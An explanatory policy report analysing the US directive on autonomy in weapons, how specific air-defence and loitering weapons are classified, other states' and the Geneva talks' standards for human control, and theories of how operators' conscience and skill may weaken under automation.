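Until 2023 the exemption covered only static defence of installations and onboard defence of platforms. It now also covers networked defence, in which the weapon, the base it protects and the supervisor may all be in different places. The exemption still requires a weapon designed so that operators can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, and a remote operator who has lost the connection cannot do that. Breaking Defense's interpretation, that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody on site is supervising it, therefore goes further than the text. But neither version of the directive has a specific rule for a supervised weapon that loses contact with its supervisor. The 2012 rule on lost communications applied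 only to semi-autonomous weapons.

The wording about people changed too. The 2012 version allowed an exempt defensive weapon to select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version allows it to select "materiel targets". Under both versions, a gun that picks out individual soldiers is not exempt, but it could still enter service with senior approval.

Aircraft and tanks are harder to classify because they are equipment with people inside. Someone could have argued under the 2012 wording that selecting a crewed tank meant selecting humans, but the 2023 wording makes that argument harder. The change probably made little difference in practice, because Patriot and Aegis were built to shoot down crewed aircraft, and the department is unlikely to have written a 2012 exemption that didn't cover those systems.

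### Defending vehicles with nobody aboard

The 2023 revision added an exemption from senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones, ground robots and uncrewed vessels against materiel targets. Under the 2012 text, a supervised autonomous gun on an uncrewed ship would have needed that review, because its exemption for supervised weapons covered only crewed platforms. A vessel like the Navy's experimental ship Sea Hunter could now carry such a gun without review if the Navy deployed it operationally.

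This exemption is looser than the one for crewed ships and bases. It requires neither that the defence be local nor that the attack be time-critical or part of a saturation attack. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a lot depends on the word "defending". A drone in enemy territory is in danger from almost everything around it, so almost any shot could count as defence. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has a cannon for self-defence. If it came upon a tank formation, it could open fire even if no one had obtained senior approval for the weapon, provided that it did not target people.

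The robot dog would still need a supervisor with the power to stop it, and the rules on testing, legal review and human judgment would still apply. But it has no crew, so the usual argument for letting a computer select targets, that the crew will die if the computer waits for permission, does not hold. Losing a drone means losing money and perhaps a mission, which is a weaker reason than saving a crew to risk hitting the wrong vehicle.

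### Jamming

The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, and it does not require an operator who can intervene. A ship's radar jammer is the obvious example. Some versions of the US Navy's AN/SLQ-32 can detect an incoming missile's radar and transmit signals to confuse it, and a fully automatic version would appear to qualify.

The 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as the example. The word "some" matters because that version's glossary counted antiradiation weapons, which home in on radar transmitters, as electronic attack. A munition like the Harpy destroys a radar with explosives, so it is kinetic and does not qualify for this exemption.

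### When an upgrade needs a review

Militaries upgrade old weapons more often than they buy new ones, and the rules for upgrades depend on whether senior officials have already reviewed the weapon. The test of whether an upgrade changes a weapon substantially applies only to autonomous weapons that these officials have already approved. An upgraded version of a weapon they have never reviewed needs a review only if it is autonomous and its intended use is not exempt.

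Phalanx and similar weapons have therefore not been subject to the test of substantial change. The Dutch Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that does much the same job, received an upgrade that lets it detect targets and switch between them faster, "partly due to new algorithms", according to a Dutch naval website that Bode and Watts cite. An equivalent upgrade to an American gun would need tests and a legal review but no senior review, even if it replaced all the targeting software, as long as sailors still used the gun to defend their ship.

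New software that let the Switchblade 600 choose its own target vehicles would turn it from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one designed for attack, which would need senior review.

The directive has no explicit clause protecting weapons that were already in service in 2012. No such clause is necessary, because officials give approval before development and before fielding, and a weapon in service is past both points. Commanders must still get approval before using any weapon autonomously in a way the exemptions do not cover.

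### Six weapons classified

The directive does not name any weapon. Only the first classification in this table comes directly from its text. The others are analysts' inferences or follow from applying the definitions to published descriptions.

| Weapon | Mode | Who selects the target | Category | Senior review? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | Fired at a chosen aircraft | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | No | Official, by type of weapon |
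| Phalanx | Automatic, defending a crewed ship or base | Computer | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | Inference |
| Patriot | Automatic, defending a base | Computer | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | Inference |
| Harpy | Searching for radars | Munition | Autonomous | Yes, before US fielding | Inference |
| Switchblade 600 | Diving on a chosen vehicle | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No | Inference |
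| Altius | Operator approves each target | Operator | Semi-autonomous as used | Yes, if it also has an intended autonomous mode | Inference |

Altius is the least certain entry. Crews reportedly approve each target, but its maker, Anduril, has also marketed it as having an operator on the loop. The directive requires review of weapons that have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, even if crews never switch the autonomous one on. Whether Altius needs review therefore depends on whether the version in service has a mode that the military intends for autonomous attacks, which outsiders cannot easily tell.

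The classification of a weapon such as Patriot depends heavily on its operating mode. The missile defence project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies has described Patriot as nearly autonomous, with a person needed only for the final launch decision. Scharre and Horowitz, writing in 2015, called it a human-supervised autonomous weapon. Both descriptions can be correct, because its crew can either approve each launch or let the system fire unless someone stops it.

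### The formation that scatters

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a single target or a specific target group. The 2012 directive used the term "specific target group" without defining it. The 2023 version defines it, but the definition does not settle a case from Just Security in which a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive, leaving it unclear whether the operator's selection still covers each tank.

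One can reasonably argue that the operator's decision still applies after the formation spreads out, because the tanks are the same ones the operator chose. It would be odd if an enemy could cancel that decision by dispersing. The directive already allows a missile to lock on after launch to a target that has moved.

The argument against is that the drones may be unable to tell which tanks were in the formation of ten that the operator selected. If their software can recognise only a model of tank, they will attack tanks of that model, and under the definition a model of tank is not a specific target group.

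A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Tanks that drive at 20 km/h for 20 minutes can be anywhere within 6.7 km of where they started, an area of about 140 square kilometres. In this example, the formation has ten tanks, and one other tank of the same model is somewhere in that area. If ten drones each attack a different tank at random, each drone has a 10 in 11 (91 percent) chance of hitting a member of the formation, but there is also a 91 percent chance that one of the drones hits the outsider. With five outsiders, the drones would hit an average of 3.3 of them.

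The tanks that nobody selected may be lawful enemy targets, in which case a commander might not mind. But friendly troops may have captured them, or their crews may be trying to surrender.

The operator's selection should cover a tank only if something connects it to the formation the operator saw. If a surveillance drone follows all ten tanks as they disperse and passes their positions to the munitions, the selection still applies to each tank. It also applies if reconnaissance gives good reason to believe that there are no other tanks in the area, which is the same reasoning that makes a lock-on-after-launch missile semi-autonomous. Without such tracking or reconnaissance, the munitions are choosing targets by type and acting as autonomous weapons. Searching a smaller area reduces the number of tanks from outside the formation that they might find, but they still cannot tell which tanks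 belong to it.

The department has published no answer, so this is an interpretation. On this reading, the designers determine the munition's classification when they program how it responds to losing the group of tanks. If it then keeps searching for tanks, it has an autonomous mode and needs senior review. If it breaks off or prompts the operator for a new selection, it remains semi-autonomous. Just Security recommends that the pending update of the directive clarify how tightly bounded a target group must be.

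### Did the arsenal shape the rules?

Critics suspect that the categories were written to fit weapons the military already had, and the text gives them good reason to. The semi-autonomous category expressly includes homing missiles, the exemption for defending crews seems to describe Phalanx, and the directive does not cover mines. US forces had used automation in air defence long before there was a policy on it. SAGE, a Cold War computer network that directed air defences, could eventually send updates to the "shooters" with no person in between, according to CNAS (2021).

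Fitting rules to existing weapons can be reasonable. If every homing missile had been defined as autonomous, senior officials would have had to review much of the arsenal, leaving them less time for new weapons. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is harder to defend on these grounds, because it extends a rule meant to save crews to vehicles without crews and does not protect a long-established practice.

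Bode and Watts argue more broadly that decades of use have lowered the standard of human control that states regard as acceptable. They call this an emerging norm, meaning an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour even if no government states it. Their 2021 study is based on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons like Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. The catalogue covers each system's upgrades and draws on manufacturers' publicity, government fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press.

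Bode and Watts roughly gauged human control by how long a system in automatic mode takes to go from detecting a target to engaging it, and by how many targets it can handle at once. Five of the close-in weapons reportedly respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts also examined four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They concluded that upgrades had gradually left operators with a role that was "minimal" but "impossibly complex", and that human control had become meaningless in some targeting decisions.

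The catalogue is good evidence that automation has spread, but weaker evidence about supervision. The six-second figure is the machine's reaction time, and such figures often come from the manufacturer. How long a crew has to think also depends on when it switches to automatic mode and on its rules of engagement, which Bode and Watts acknowledge are mostly secret. They chose some systems because of notorious accidents and had no comparable record of supervisors stopping mistakes, so the study cannot show how often supervision fails. At least one upgrade in the catalogue helped the supervisor. Thales, which makes the Crotale missile system, says a new infrared camera lets operators see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

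Official rules are more direct evidence of a norm than response times are, because a norm concerns what people accept. Here the directive supports Bode and Watts, because it exempts supervised defences without setting a minimum time for the supervisor to react. The department widened the exemptions in 2023. A US statute forbids systems like Patriot to use lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision", but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an expert on Patriot whom Bode and Watts quote, thinks that in practice it requires little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

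Their evidence on loitering munitions fits the thesis less well. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) examined 24 types that at least 16 states had acquired, again using open sources, and added case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers advertise most of these munitions as having a human in the loop, meaning that an operator authorises each strike and can call it off. Analysts commonly call the older Harpy autonomous, but it is unclear whether any military has used it that way. If the advertising is accurate, people have a larger role in many newer munitions than in the Harpy.

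Bode and Watts suspect that this role is sometimes nominal, because munitions that fly further and stay up longer make it harder to predict where and whom they will strike. They may be right, but open sources do not show how carefully operators check a target before approving it. Their first recommendation is that states "affirm, retain, and strengthen" the current standard of direct human assessment in real time, which implies that the standard still exists, at least on paper.

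### Limits on target, place and time

Supporters of the exemptions can reply that the main safeguard was always meant to be people's earlier decisions about what a weapon may shoot at, where and for how long, not the few seconds a supervisor has to intervene. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepted a version of this argument in 2020. It wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control because they work in relatively controlled environments, target munitions rather than people and allow a human override.

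The argument is persuasive for a gun that protects a base from mortar bombs. A mortar bomb is small and follows a steep arc that no airliner could fly. The gun fires only into a small volume of air above the base, which the crew can keep clear of aircraft. If the crew also turns on the automatic mode only during an attack, the computer has few chances to make a mistake, and the supervisor's veto adds further protection.

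The argument is less persuasive for Patriot and Aegis. They have to engage aircraft as well as missiles, so an airliner or a friendly jet can resemble a legitimate target. They also cover airspace that other people use. Time limits may be weak too, because a crew on alert may leave a system in automatic mode for hours. The directive does not limit how long a supervised defence may run, or how many targets it may engage before a person has to act again.

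Bode and Watts reply that such limits can fail, and the accidents they studied support this. They still recommend limits on where, for how long, in what surroundings and against which targets loitering munitions are used. The disagreement is about whether limits can replace a supervisor who understands the situation. Limits nearly can when the targets are mortar bombs over a base, but in shared airspace someone still has to be able to tell one aircraft from another.

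### Counting the software as part of the weapon

All these exemptions rest on the assumption that officials can identify a weapon to classify. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argue in a 2026 paper that this assumption is out of date. The software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them may be making the decisions that the directive is about, while each drone only flies where it is sent. If officials examine only the drone, they may find a simple semi-autonomous munition and miss the software that chose its target.

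Bondar and Mande propose defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one. They point out that the directive's existing test concerns what the human does, not what the weapon is made of, so including software would be consistent with it. They also urge the United States to start experimenting with autonomy immediately, because Russia is already learning from its use in Ukraine.

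A program that finds a hundred trucks and sends drones to attack them without needing approval would count as autonomous under the proposed definition. It would need senior review because it would be attacking rather than defending. If an officer had to approve each truck, the program would no longer select and engage targets without human intervention, so it could at most be a semi-autonomous weapon. That classification would still be a change, because the directive's rules on testing, interfaces and operator training would apply to the program. But it would be exempt from senior review, no matter how quickly the officer approved the targets.

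Elsewhere in the paper, Bondar and Mande suggest covering any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include the approval-based program, but it might also include software that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers. A workable rule would have to cover software that nominates particular targets, but not everything that helps an army fight. The 2023 definition of target selection is a starting point. It changed the meaning from determining that a target "is to be engaged", as in 2012, to identifying a target "for engagement", which is close to what target-ranking software does.

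## What other militaries and the United Nations talks require

Other governments have chosen standards about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement", and diplomats in Geneva spent three years working on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". These phrases give little detail about the supervisor's job. More useful questions are how well supervisors must understand the weapon, how long they have to decide, whether they can stop an attack, and what limits apply to targets, area and duration.

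### Britain and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy requires human involvement in "weapons which identify, select and attack targets", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The ministry also says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. Human involvement can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating parameters in advance. A British crew could therefore meet the standard by fixing a gun's field of fire and target criteria before an attack, even if nobody watched the gun afterwards.

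The policy comes with five ethical principles. One requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and another requires clearly defined means of human control. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns these principles into duties for project teams. The principles don't set a minimum decision time or a maximum search area.

In June 2026 British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there should always be a human in the loop but that Britain must be able to remove the human when necessary, because its adversaries would not care about having one. The 2022 wording may already allow this, since it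 accepts parameters set in advance. The published standard does not seem to have changed since. In September, under a new prime minister, Britain's delegate in Geneva still called it critical to "maintain human judgment".

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", for systems that people can understand, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover all military uses of AI, including logistics, and set no limits on targets, area or duration. They may not cover an older defensive gun that follows fixed rules, because it may not count as AI.

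### China's narrow category

China's 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control for its whole mission, cannot be terminated once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and teaches itself behaviour beyond what humans expect. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. Almost no weapon would then qualify, and a developer could avoid the category by adding an off switch. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, so banning this category would add little.

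China's paper sets a stricter standard for weapons it classes as acceptable, which people must be able to suspend at any time. A radar-hunting munition that its crew cannot recall would not meet that standard. But it would not count as unacceptable either, because it attacks only radars, so the paper leaves its status unclear.

### The expert group in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. A Group of Governmental Experts, made up of national delegations, has led the work on autonomous weapons. From 2024 to 2026, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, ran its negotiations on a "rolling text" of elements for a possible agreement.

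The text has two tiers, prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest. The December 2025 version, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibits states from using an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Most of these prohibitions restate existing law.

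The regulations matter more to supervisors. Under them, states should put weapons under a responsible chain of command and ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations. They should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and limit the weapon to military objects within a defined perimeter. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission parameters. Operators should get understandable interfaces and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do.

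The draft also calls for weapons that someone can deactivate in time "and/or" that destroy or neutralise themselves. A munition with a self-destruct timer could meet this clause even if nobody could deactivate it. The timer limits how long a mistake can continue, but it would not protect a bus that the munition had already targeted.

Earlier drafts were stricter. A November 2024 version prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft kept a duty to ensure such control but did not explicitly ban weapons that lack it, an omission Human Rights Watch complained about in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026).

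### Whose control?

At the group's last session, in September 2026, delegations argued over whether to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement", so that "human" would no longer modify "control". According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one of the controls that lawful use may require. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human.

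Under the new order, the control can be a geographic boundary programmed into the weapon, provided a person judged beforehand that the boundary was adequate. It is easier to argue under the older order that someone must be able to act during the attack.

Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, when a human could hardly intervene meaningfully. The objection is sound for a fast sea-skimming missile but weaker for a slower one, and a crew can still switch off the automatic mode between attacks. A rule could require that operators be able to stop a weapon whenever there is time to do so.

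Several states wanted more specific wording. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a treaty in 2018 to ensure "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 had introduced that term in 2013 to exclude cases in which a person merely presses a button when a light comes on. In September, Bangladesh's delegate warned that allowing "indirect" control should not make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats users' functional understanding of a system as key to meaningful control. By that measure, a supervisor who can stop a weapon but cannot tell when it is wrong does not have meaningful control of it.

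The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. The report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But states including Russia and the United States secured the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, qualities that help a supervisor recognise a malfunction. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

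### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants treaty bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. It would restrict all others, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. These restrictions, first published in 2021, would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. They would also allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and require supervision that allows timely intervention.

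The ICRC's delegate said in September that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which does not always require direct control of the weapon itself. Users must be able to anticipate and limit those effects, but the ICRC does not demand that someone steer or watch every weapon.

The delegate also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. A lorry or a bridge becomes a lawful target because of how an army uses it, and it may be a protected civilian object again by the time a munition arrives. Sensors can recognise a bridge but usually cannot detect whether an army is still using it.

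The ICRC also asked to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the chair's latest suggestions had dropped. A hypothetical case suggests that this limit is not redundant, though some considered it so because limits on area and duration already restrict the scale of an attack. Suppose software directs 100 munitions over a small area for 15 minutes and picks a wrong target once in every 20 attacks. If all of them strike, about five will hit something they should not, even if the software obeys the limits on area and duration. If a person has to authorise each batch of ten, an average of 0.5 wrong strikes will occur before someone looks again.

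The table compares the standards by what they ask for. The row for the Geneva talks uses the December 2025 draft.

| Standard | Knowledge of the weapon | Minimum time to decide | Power to stop an attack | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Appropriate understanding | None | Optional, if preset parameters suffice | Optional, no figures |
| NATO, for AI | Understandable systems | None | Able to disengage or deactivate | None specified |
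| China, "acceptable" weapons | No specific test | None | Able to suspend at any time | Laws of war only |
| Geneva draft | Training and clear interfaces | None | Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Targets, area, duration, number of engagements |
| ICRC | Able to anticipate effects | None | Timely intervention | Targets, area, duration, scale, surroundings |

None of them gives the supervisor a minimum number of seconds. The Geneva measures set no maximum area or duration either, as the ICRC's delegate pointed out while defending them against states that wanted to make them optional. Canada's delegate, for example, did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations.

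### Existing air defences under each standard

The US directive exempts many defensive weapons from senior review, but the Geneva report's definition has no such exception. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded in the closing session that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Phalanx therefore appears to count as a lethal autonomous weapon system, even though its usual targets are missiles.

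Being included does not make Phalanx illegal. It fires at military objects over a short range, and its crew can turn it off. If the crew also limits how long the automatic mode runs, the gun should satisfy the December draft and come close to satisfying the ICRC. Patriot is a harder case because it covers shared airspace. Its crews might need to close that airspace, or restrict the automatic mode to ballistic missiles, before they could claim to anticipate and limit its effects.

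Britain's standard would permit either system if its crew chose suitable settings. Both would also pass China's test because people can suspend them. Carns told the Financial Times that some British missile systems can already identify and strike targets, according to an account of the interview by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Türkiye, *İngiliz ordusu ölümcül saldırılara, ‘insan onayı’ olmadan izin vermeyi değerlendiriyor* (2026).

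A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft falls outside the Geneva definition, which excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch explained that a group could be "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A class of targets from which the system picks does not count. This is close to the American distinction, and it suggests that drones would be autonomous if they hunted for any tank of the right model after a formation scattered. In another United Nations transcript, from earlier that week, Norway's delegate defined a group more narrowly, saying that its members must share a place and time, like a convoy on a road. By that definition, the tanks in a formation might no longer qualify once they had spread across a valley.

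### Automation bias and lost skill

Under the December draft, states "should" take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The draft does not specify the measures, so a warning in a training manual might be enough. This clause may have survived the September cuts, since Human Rights Watch's account of them does not mention it. The British and NATO principles on bias are mainly about bias in AI systems and their data rather than automation bias.

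An earlier draft, from July 2024, had a more useful safeguard. It also counted weapons as autonomous if they needed only "nominal human input" after activation, according to Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). That would have covered a system whose operator approves every target without checking. The December 2025 draft omits this clause, so a person's approval may keep a weapon outside the definition no matter how little thought the person gives it. The clause would have been hard to apply, though, because logs do not show how carefully an operator checked.

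The December draft does not require states to prevent skill loss. Like the US directive, it calls for training in the weapon and its rules but not for practice without the automation, and it makes people legally responsible but does not address whether they feel responsible.

### The November conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their five-yearly Review Conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. More than 100 states favoured a treaty. Ukraine, which is using large numbers of drones in its war, was among those that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The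 United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

Early on 21 November, the members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations objected to that word. The expert group can recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations.

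### A binding rule or national policy

Supporters of a treaty want rules that a government cannot change by itself. As the British debate in June shows, ministers could loosen a national standard because they expected an enemy to have none. Austria's delegate argued that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The UN human rights office also worries that weapons which target people will reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports.

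Russia's delegate told the same preparatory meeting that the existing laws of war fully apply and he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. He also claimed autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States likewise prefers national guidelines, and in September it sought flexibility on human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

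Existing law seems insufficient on supervision. It requires an attacker to anticipate and limit harm, but delegations that all accept it disagreed about whether the controls on a weapon have to be human. A treaty could settle that question, though one based on the September report would probably leave much of it open. The main advantage of such a treaty over national policy would be that it is harder to abandon.

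Compliance would also be difficult to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot easily check which settings crews will use in war. This gives a government that distrusts its rivals some reason to avoid an agreement. Published national rules on testing and training would be easier to agree on and could still help supervisors, but they would not constrain rivals that publish none.

According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block a text. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took that route in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving it.

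## Why supervision might weaken conscience and skill

Military rules on autonomy rely on a supervisor who cares what a weapon does and can tell when it is going wrong. Some scholars doubt that supervisors keep these qualities. According to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life* (2024), Neil Renic of the Centre for Military Studies in Copenhagen told a conference in Vienna that operators of autonomous weapons lose both the capacity and the inclination to question them morally. These would be failures of skill and conscience respectively. Several theories explain how either could happen, and a few explain why it might not. They are not evidence about real crews, but each implies something researchers could look for.

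The theories are easier to compare when applied to one imaginary operator. She works in a command post far behind the front, where software combines drone video with intercepted radio signals and proposes vehicles to attack. For each vehicle, her screen shows a small picture, a position on a map and the software's confidence score. She presses "approve" or "reject", another unit carries out any strike she approves, and the next vehicle appears.

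### How people switch off self-condemnation

In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) wrote that people ordinarily adopt standards of right and wrong, watch their own conduct, and hold back from acts for which they would condemn themselves. He argued that this control operates only when something activates it, so people can do serious harm without giving up their standards. He noted that adolescents who differ widely in delinquency hold much the same moral values in the abstract. If he is right, an operator might give normal answers to a questionnaire about her values even when her conscience is not restraining her.

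Bandura listed eight mechanisms that stop self-condemnation from starting. Six of them bear closely on the operator.

*Moral justification* presents a harmful act as serving a worthy purpose. Bandura thought that armies turn civilians into fighters this way, by changing how recruits see killing, not their personalities. An operator may tell herself that each strike she approves stops a vehicle from shelling her own side's troops. That may well be true, which makes this mechanism hard to test. Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, point out that people sometimes act against a general principle they still hold, as when they break a promise but still believe that people should keep promises. Although the operator presses the same button either way, she has used her conscience if she weighed the harm of killing against the harm of letting the vehicle go,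 but not if she recited the justification before looking at the picture.

*Euphemistic labelling* means using mild words for harm. Bandura's military examples include "servicing the target" for bombing and "collateral damage" for dead civilians. He also thought that people excuse themselves with passive sentences that leave out the agent, or with sentences that make an object the agent. One driver told police that a telephone pole "was approaching" and then struck his car. The operator's log may contain entries such as "target nominated" and "target serviced", neither of which mentions a person.

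*Displacement of responsibility* means shifting the blame to an authority. Bandura had human authorities in mind, such as a commander who promises to answer for the result. The operator also has software that may seem more reliable than her own judgment, so "the system gave it 94" can replace "I had orders". Bandura added that people can feel a strong duty to their superiors but no accountability for the effects of their work, and that such people make the best functionaries. The operator could therefore follow every step of the procedure and report faults promptly while feeling nothing about the strikes, so her diligence would not show that her conscience was working.

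*Diffusion of responsibility* spreads the blame over many people. With a semi-autonomous weapon, engineers train the software, a commander sets the rules, the operator approves the target and a drone crew fires. Bandura argued that disengagement is easiest for intermediaries, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. He described a prison guard who took part in 126 executions. The guard's job was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair, and he explained that he "wasn't the executioner". An operator who thinks of her approval as one check among several is in a similar position.

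*Disregard of consequences* is easiest when the suffering is out of sight or comes later. The operator has moved on to another vehicle by the time the strike happens, and nobody shows her the result, so she can disregard any deaths without having to deny them.

*Dehumanisation*, in Bandura's sense, means regarding victims as less than human. A picture of a vehicle with a score beside it has a weaker effect, since it only omits the people inside. But Bandura counted automation among the conditions of modern life that lead people to treat one another impersonally, and omitting the people may be enough to weaken conscience if the operator never wonders who is in the vehicle.

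Bandura's other two mechanisms are flattering comparison and blaming the victim. The operator might think that tired soldiers make more mistakes than the software, or that the enemy chose to park beside a school.

Bandura thought that disengagement grows gradually. People feel some discomfort at first, feel less as they repeat the act, and eventually do routinely what once troubled them. The operator should feel less discomfort in her tenth week than in her first, and she may spend less time on each picture. Working faster isn't enough to show disengagement, because people also speed up as they learn a job. Her speed would point to disengagement if her errors also rose, or if she slowed down again once someone made her personally answerable.

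Bandura applied the theory to armed drones in *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (2017). In *Drone crews and moral engagement*, Lee (2017) objected that this account assumed a narrow and illegitimate use of force by American drones. Bandura replied in *Moral disengagement revisited* (2017) that people at war can be morally engaged in a mission while disengaging from the killing it requires. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory can then fit both a passionately committed operator and an indifferent one. For a fair test, researchers have to state in advance which mechanism they are testing and how they expect it to change the operator's behavior.

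### Distance built into the screen

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, examined the equipment between the operator and the target in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) extended the idea of moral buffers to any interface through which people can cause harm, including medical ones.

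A moral buffer is a layer, such as a computer interface or an automated recommendation, that lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. Cummings regarded it as related to moral disengagement but distinct. The buffer is a feature of the equipment or procedure that may help a person disengage.

Interface designers can create a buffer in several ways. A screen removes the sights and sounds that would arouse sympathy. For this point, Cummings drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people refused more often when they could see the person they believed they were hurting. Controls that resemble a video game may add to the sense of detachment. Operators can see an automated recommendation as an instruction from a legitimate authority, or may come to see the computer as a teammate who shares the responsibility. A designer could strengthen the buffer unintentionally,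 for instance by highlighting "approve" in advance or cropping the picture so tightly that it leaves out the house next door.

Cummings suggested that designers involve as few people as possible in each decision, because people who work in groups tend to feel less responsible. This conflicts with the common instinct to add a second checker. Suppose one operator working alone misses 10 percent of wrong proposals. Two equally careful operators who judge independently would both miss only 1 percent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and misses 35 percent, both will miss about 12 percent, which is more than one operator would miss alone.

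Designers could also weaken the buffer by showing the operator who is near the target and what the strike did. That might make her more careful, but it would probably make the job more distressing.

One objection is that soldiers killed from a distance long before automation. Cummings relied on Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer and psychologist, who argued that resistance to killing is strongest in hand-to-hand fighting and weakest among bomber and artillery crews. (Grossman drew partly on claims about Second World War riflemen that historians have disputed.) If he is right, gunners in 1916, who had no computers, had a stronger buffer than an operator watching live video. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly argues that AI accelerates a long trend towards distance without fundamentally altering the moral structure of warfare. The chapter warns instead about the temptation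 to treat machine outputs as "moral insulation".

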